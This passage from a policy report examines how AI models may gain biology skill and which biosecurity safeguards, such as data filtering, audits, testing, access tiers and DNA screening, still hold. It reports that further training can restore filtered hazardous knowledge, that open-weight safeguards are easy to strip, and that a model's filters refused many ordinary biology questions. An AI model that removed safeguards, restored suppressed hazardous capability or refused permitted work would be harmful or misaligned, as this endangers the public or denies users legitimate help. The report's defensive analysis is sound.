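If the answer to the first question is yes, that would suggest that spillover is the main source of gains, provided the developer also removed the biology hidden in other subjects. A yes to the second would show that laboratory rewards are practical, but showing that they are decisive would require a comparison with recorded results, like the one suggested for Lila.

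Other signs will be less direct. For example, the system cards that developers publish to describe a new model and its safety tests may begin to mention training on science tasks or laboratory results.

| Sign | Forecast it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Models from many developers gain in biology whenever they gain in mathematics | Spillover | All of them added biology tasks at the same time |
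| Specialist models stay ahead of later general models | Environments | Developers kept the best scientific text for the specialists |
| System cards list thousands of science tasks with program-checked answers | Environments | The tasks made up a small part of training and did little |
| Models design better experiments in fields where no records existed | Laboratory rewards | Someone collected the records privately |
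| Robots or people guided by a model do better at the bench, with no gain in mathematics | Environments or laboratory rewards | Better cameras, robots or written instructions |

The last sign would count strongly against spillover, but it could not distinguish between the other two forecasts, because a model can also learn to give better bench advice from recorded failures.

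## What each path does to the laboratory brake

Of the three paths, only laboratory rewards still need an experiment for every score, and companies have lawful reasons to pay for those experiments. The possible replacements for the laboratory brake therefore differ between the paths.

| Question | Spillover | Environments without a laboratory | Laboratory rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the check? | Developers, who want better mathematics and code anyway | Whoever builds the task, mostly once | A well-funded company, for every experiment |
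| Who else could repeat it? | Anyone who can train a large model | Anyone who can train a model and has the tasks | Few organisations, though anyone can copy the finished weights |
| What can an overseer see? | Ordinary training, then test scores | Tasks, data and graders, if the developer shows them | Buildings, robots, orders and records |
| Which safeguard acts? | Filtering of pretraining text, tests before release | Limits on tasks and data, audits | Screening of customers and orders, security for weights |
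| What is left of the brake? | Almost nothing | Delay on questions that nobody has measured | Cost and delay, which money can reduce |

### Skill that nobody chose to train

A rule that required a review before any training on biology would miss spillover, because a training run on mathematics and code contains no biology tasks. The developer can't easily narrow the training either, because many customers pay for help with mathematics and code.

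That leaves testing before release as the main safeguard. Written tests can no longer rule out danger, and a laboratory trial takes longer than a release schedule allows. In its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, could spend its effort better by first deciding which outcomes would be worst, then identifying the abilities that would contribute to them, and only then writing tests.

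Even a good test of an AI model needs an agreed response to a worrying result. The experts interviewed for the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, say that evaluators have produced many measurements without anyone first settling how much risk is acceptable. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that work on evaluating models has run ahead of practical steps to reduce the risk. Harvard's Belfer Center says that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release, auditing them or stopping their deployment. Testing can replace the laboratory brake only if someone has the authority to act on the results, and at present that is mostly the developer.

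### Removing text before the model reads it

A developer can also act earlier by removing hazardous documents from the pretraining text. This should reduce spillover if spillover works by elicitation, because training on mathematics cannot draw out knowledge that the model never stored.

Suppose a model was trained on the facts needed to answer 80% of a set of questions but uses them correctly only half the time, so it scores 40%. If mathematics training raises its success on familiar material to 75%, its score rises to 60%, a gain of 20 points. If filtering had left the model with the facts for only 20% of the questions, the same training would raise its score from 10% to 15%, a gain of 5 points. Filtering would therefore have removed three-quarters of the spillover without changing the mathematics training. Filtering would remove less of the spillover if the training teaches general habits,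 because a model that reasons well may work out or look up facts it was not trained on.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then cleared some of the harmless ones. The stricter version, which used only the keywords, removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They measured the effect with harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge.

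When questions were shown without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

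Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text restored none of the missing knowledge. This is the closest the study comes to testing spillover, and the result is encouraging, but training on encyclopaedia text is very different from reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models were also small, had no training in reasoning, and answered only short questions. A direct test of spillover would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same mathematics training and compare how much each gained on the biology questions.

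Filtered models still did well when given a passage that contained the answer, because they could still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can already find the right passage needs the model less. They also suggest that a developer that keeps control of its model could make use of this ability by filtering the training text and then connecting a restricted database for trusted users only.

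Later studies agree that filtering works better on larger models but disagree about how long its effects last. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. They call pretraining filters a blunt instrument because their classifier recognises text about a subject, not text that builds a skill. This is a serious limit because spillover consists largely of skill.

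*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that left out viral proteins. This filtering worsened predictions about viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely changed predictions about other proteins. However, further training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance with modest resources. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control who gets the models or the data.

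Other researchers are trying to make the ignorance last longer, or to avoid it altogether:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternate normal pretraining with steps that push the model away from the unwanted text. With medical writing as a harmless stand-in, a one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much later training to recover as it did after filtering alone.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines a subject to a set of parameters that the developer can delete afterwards. In a test with biology articles from Wikipedia, this removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.
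- *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the hazardous sentences but marks them, then trains the model to refuse unless the mark is present. Legitimate scientists could still use the knowledge. It also stays in the weights, so the method suits models whose developer controls access.

### Tasks that an auditor could read

A developer builds a dedicated science environment deliberately and can leave out whole areas of biology. A reviewer can read the tasks and see what earns a reward. Reviewing the tasks is in some ways easier than testing the finished model, because the grader defines exactly which behaviour the training will reinforce. A reviewer could ask how many tasks concern recall, analysis or design, who wrote them, and whether the model's score rose on tasks that the developer had not meant to include.

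The review depends on records that the developer can't quietly change. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose such records for software that designs biological material. At the moment, a company that receives an order cannot easily tell what the designer was trying to achieve. Part of their solution is a hash chain, in which each record carries a short digital fingerprint computed from its contents and from the fingerprint before it:

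$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the new record and $H$ is the function that computes the fingerprint. Changing any old record changes its fingerprint and all the later ones, so anyone who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice. A developer could log its training tasks the same way. The log would show that nobody had altered an entry, but not that the entries were complete or the training was wise.

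Berke and colleagues regard the technology as mature. The harder problems are that no institution exists to run the shared system, the paperwork would burden some researchers more than others, and few regulators have the staff to read the records. The staff shortage would be worse for training environments, since a single run can include hundreds of thousands of tasks.

Audits also stop working once tasks are public. A collection like the one in *BioAlchemy* takes a lot of work to write, but later users can easily copy it and add what the first developer left out. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, is more worried about open tools and data from universities than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she proposes tiered access that would reserve the datasets most open to misuse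 for legitimate scientists. She also wants large new projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases.

NTI expects private data to give well-funded companies a growing advantage, and notes that secrecy leaves outsiders knowing less about what those companies' models can do. Public tasks are therefore easier to inspect than private ones but harder to contain. Giving an independent auditor confidential access would help with private tasks. For public tasks, the important decision is whether to publish, and a dataset's author usually makes it alone.

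### Few laboratories, many copies

A long training run with laboratory rewards is estimated to cost roughly $10 million at Ginkgo's lowest price, which suggests that a company that wants better medicines will pay for one. The general skills its model learns are not specific to medicine. The cost limits who can train such a model first, but it does much less to limit what the model can do afterwards.

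NTI finds that rented robot laboratories can still automate only particular workflows, not the full range of a human researcher's tasks. But its experts expect systems that design molecules, test them and retrain in a continuous automated cycle within two to five years. They warn that the gains could compound quickly and be hard to reverse, and that such systems might remove the need for laboratory expertise, which now holds many designs back. This is expert opinion, and the models may be specialised for molecules rather than general language models. It is also uncertain whether the gains would compound, since cells would take just as long to grow and people would still have to set up each new kind of problem.

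A government that wanted to inspect these laboratories could find them, because they need a building, robots, trained staff and steady deliveries, all of which leave records. The trained model, however, is a file that the company can publish or somebody can steal. The Belfer Center notes that no comprehensive federal regime sets security standards for model weights.

Other developers can also catch up on their own. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, give some idea of how fast. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that these models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, but they relied on studies from 2024. Maiwald and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that open models might spread frontier abilities "a few months after their release". RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Guerra, does not estimate the lag, but it reports that the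 open models her team tested were "quite comparable" to frontier ones and that their safeguards were easy to remove.

The current lag is therefore probably months, though nobody has published a reliable figure for biology. It may be longer in biology than in programming, given how far open models trailed OpenAI's on GeneBench-Pro. For skill learned from laboratory rewards, it could be longer still, because a competitor would need either its own experiments or the recorded results. If the weights leak, the lag is zero, and nobody can recall the copies.

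### Whether harmless practice carries over

Nearly all biology training has a lawful purpose, so the risk depends heavily on whether skill learned from harmless tasks also helps with harmful ones.

Some of it probably does. Reading an ambiguous result, planning controls and working out why an experiment failed are useful whatever the experiment is for. The Active Site trial relied on this overlap when it used harmless tasks as stand-ins. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also support this, since they could apply ordinary reading and reasoning to a subject left out of their training.

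Much of the evidence on training suggests otherwise. FutureHouse's agents did not generalise from one kind of task to another, and Lorup's small model got no better at a second laboratory problem after mastering the first. If training a model on one harmless task doesn't improve it at a similar harmless task, there is less reason to expect improvement at a harmful one. NTI adds that large models of biological sequences still do badly on cases very different from their training data.

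Maiwald and colleagues' protein models provide the most direct measurements, which support both sides. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how changes affect ordinary proteins. On the withheld proteins, they improved only 36% as much, although the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60% because there were few tests. When the filter removed only some families of proteins, predictions got worse mostly for those families.

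But further training on laboratory measurements of permitted proteins alone restored part of what the largest filtered model had lost, closing 63% of its original gap on one set of tests and 33% on another. An unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed ahead. Each figure comes from a single training run per model. Maiwald and colleagues stress that being able to predict what a change does to a protein is not the same as being able to cause harm.

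The two sides are probably right about different skills. Methods such as data analysis and planning carry over fairly well, especially in larger models, while specific facts and predictions about unfamiliar material carry over poorly. A developer who leaves hazardous topics out of a training environment would therefore keep the model ignorant of some facts but still teach it the methods. Leaving those topics out is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests before release.

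When a model is trained on rewards from laboratory experiments, a reviewer who approves the experiments one at a time may correctly judge each one harmless while the model learns a general skill from thousands of them together. Only a test of the model would reveal that skill.

### Which safeguards still act

The safeguards that companies and governments now use or propose act at different points, so a change in how models learn weakens only some of them.

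| Safeguard | Spillover | Environments without a laboratory | Laboratory rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining text | Limits recall more than reasoning | Weakened if the tasks teach what the filter removed | Weakened if the experiments do |
| Reviewing training tasks | Finds no biology | Works for private tasks | Works, but may miss general skill |
| Testing before release | Works, within the limits of the tests | The same | The same |
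| Access tiers | Work while the developer controls the weights | The same, if the data also stay restricted | The same |
| Screening customers of robot laboratories | Does not touch training | Does not touch training | Covers rented laboratories, not a company's own |
| Screening DNA orders | Acts after training | Acts after training | Acts during and after training |
| Outbreak detection and response | Works | Works | Works |

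Access tiers let vetted users do more with a model than the public can. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind this way. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions, as Hindustan Times reports. It then cut the mistaken refusals by about 85% in August and began admitting vetted life scientists in September. Tiers suit all three paths because they don't depend on how a model acquired its skill.

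Access tiers are also only as effective as the controls that enforce them. NTI cites reports that people gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although Anthropic had limited it to selected cybersecurity partners. Tiers have no effect on open-weight models.

Screening acts on physical work, so it would still help even if every digital control failed. A robot laboratory that sells time to outsiders can check both the customer and the experiment, and Ginkgo has to screen the researchers who use its service. Companies that own their laboratories, such as Lila, have no outside customers to check, so they are subject to ordinary biosafety rules and their suppliers' checks instead.

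Companies that make DNA to order are among the most important suppliers. According to the Belfer Center, existing US screening rules improve practice in federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S.3741, a bill that would require suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking for such a law, but Congress had not passed one by late October, according to Hindustan Times.

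Analysts quoted by NTI doubt that the bill's method of comparing orders with known sequences will be enough once AI tools can produce unfamiliar ones. Some proposals would add a check of what a sequence does. Google DeepMind has shown an early version of SynthID Bio, which hides a watermark in AI-designed proteins. A watermark could help investigators trace a design if the designer used a tool that adds one.

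Since every safeguard has gaps, RAND (2026) recommends using nine together. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one screens biological suppliers' products and customers. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI and by sharing warning signs. The other three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a fast response to outbreaks.

Losing access to information or materials may defeat a lone individual, but a state programme can probably work around it and may be deterred only by the prospect of failure or discovery. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of the RAND report, explains that sharing records matters because someone who spreads their activity over several AI models and suppliers may look harmless to each company but suspicious to an analyst who sees all the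 records. RAND also finds that several of the nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

The mix of safeguards should change with the path. If most of the gains come from spillover, restricting biology training will do little, and more effort should go to testing, monitoring and response. If most come from training environments, controlling data becomes more valuable. If most come from rewards based on laboratory results, spending on inspections and on security for model weights would be justified, because there would be few places to protect.

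Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, belongs to the last row of the table. The government's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government is committing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are committing up to £200 million, mostly in kind. OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic promises up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

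This work would be useful on every path, and against natural outbreaks too. But the announcement gives the lab no role in inspecting how companies train their models. Testing remains with Britain's AI Security Institute, which gets extra money in the same package (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

### Medicine and defence against the risk

Supporters of wide access argue that the same skills will cure diseases and strengthen defences. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that DeepMind has more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Delay would also harm people, since some die every day of diseases that better research might cure.

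The main counterargument is that biology favours the attacker. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about an earlier RAND analysis, explains that defenders have to stop every dangerous pathogen, while an attacker needs only one to get through. Defenders' only advantage is better access to money, tools and knowledge, which cheap, widely available AI could erode. Medical benefits also arrive slowly, because even if a model designs a new vaccine quickly, the vaccine still needs trials and factories.

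Suppose, for illustration, opening a model to everyone would save 10,000 lives a year and an attack would kill 10 million people. Open access would then be worthwhile if it raised the yearly chance of an attack by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence, so people who agree on the medical benefits can still reach opposite conclusions about open access.

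Access tiers, if they are possible, change the choice. If vetted scientists produced 90% of the benefit and 10% of the added risk, extending access to everyone would save another 1,000 lives a year but add the other 90% of the risk. That extension would be worthwhile only if full access raised the yearly chance of an attack by less than about 0.011 percentage points, a limit nine times as strict as the one without tiers. This is the best argument for what Guerra calls managed access in place of blanket prohibitions, and it holds for a wide range of numbers as long as most of the benefit comes from people a developer can vet.

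Tiers cannot restrict access for long if open-weight models reach the same skill within months. The delay would still help defenders who use the restricted models to find weaknesses and prepare treatments before everyone has the same tools. But RAND expects some of its nine safeguards to take years to build, so a head start of a few months is useful mainly to governments that have already started building them.
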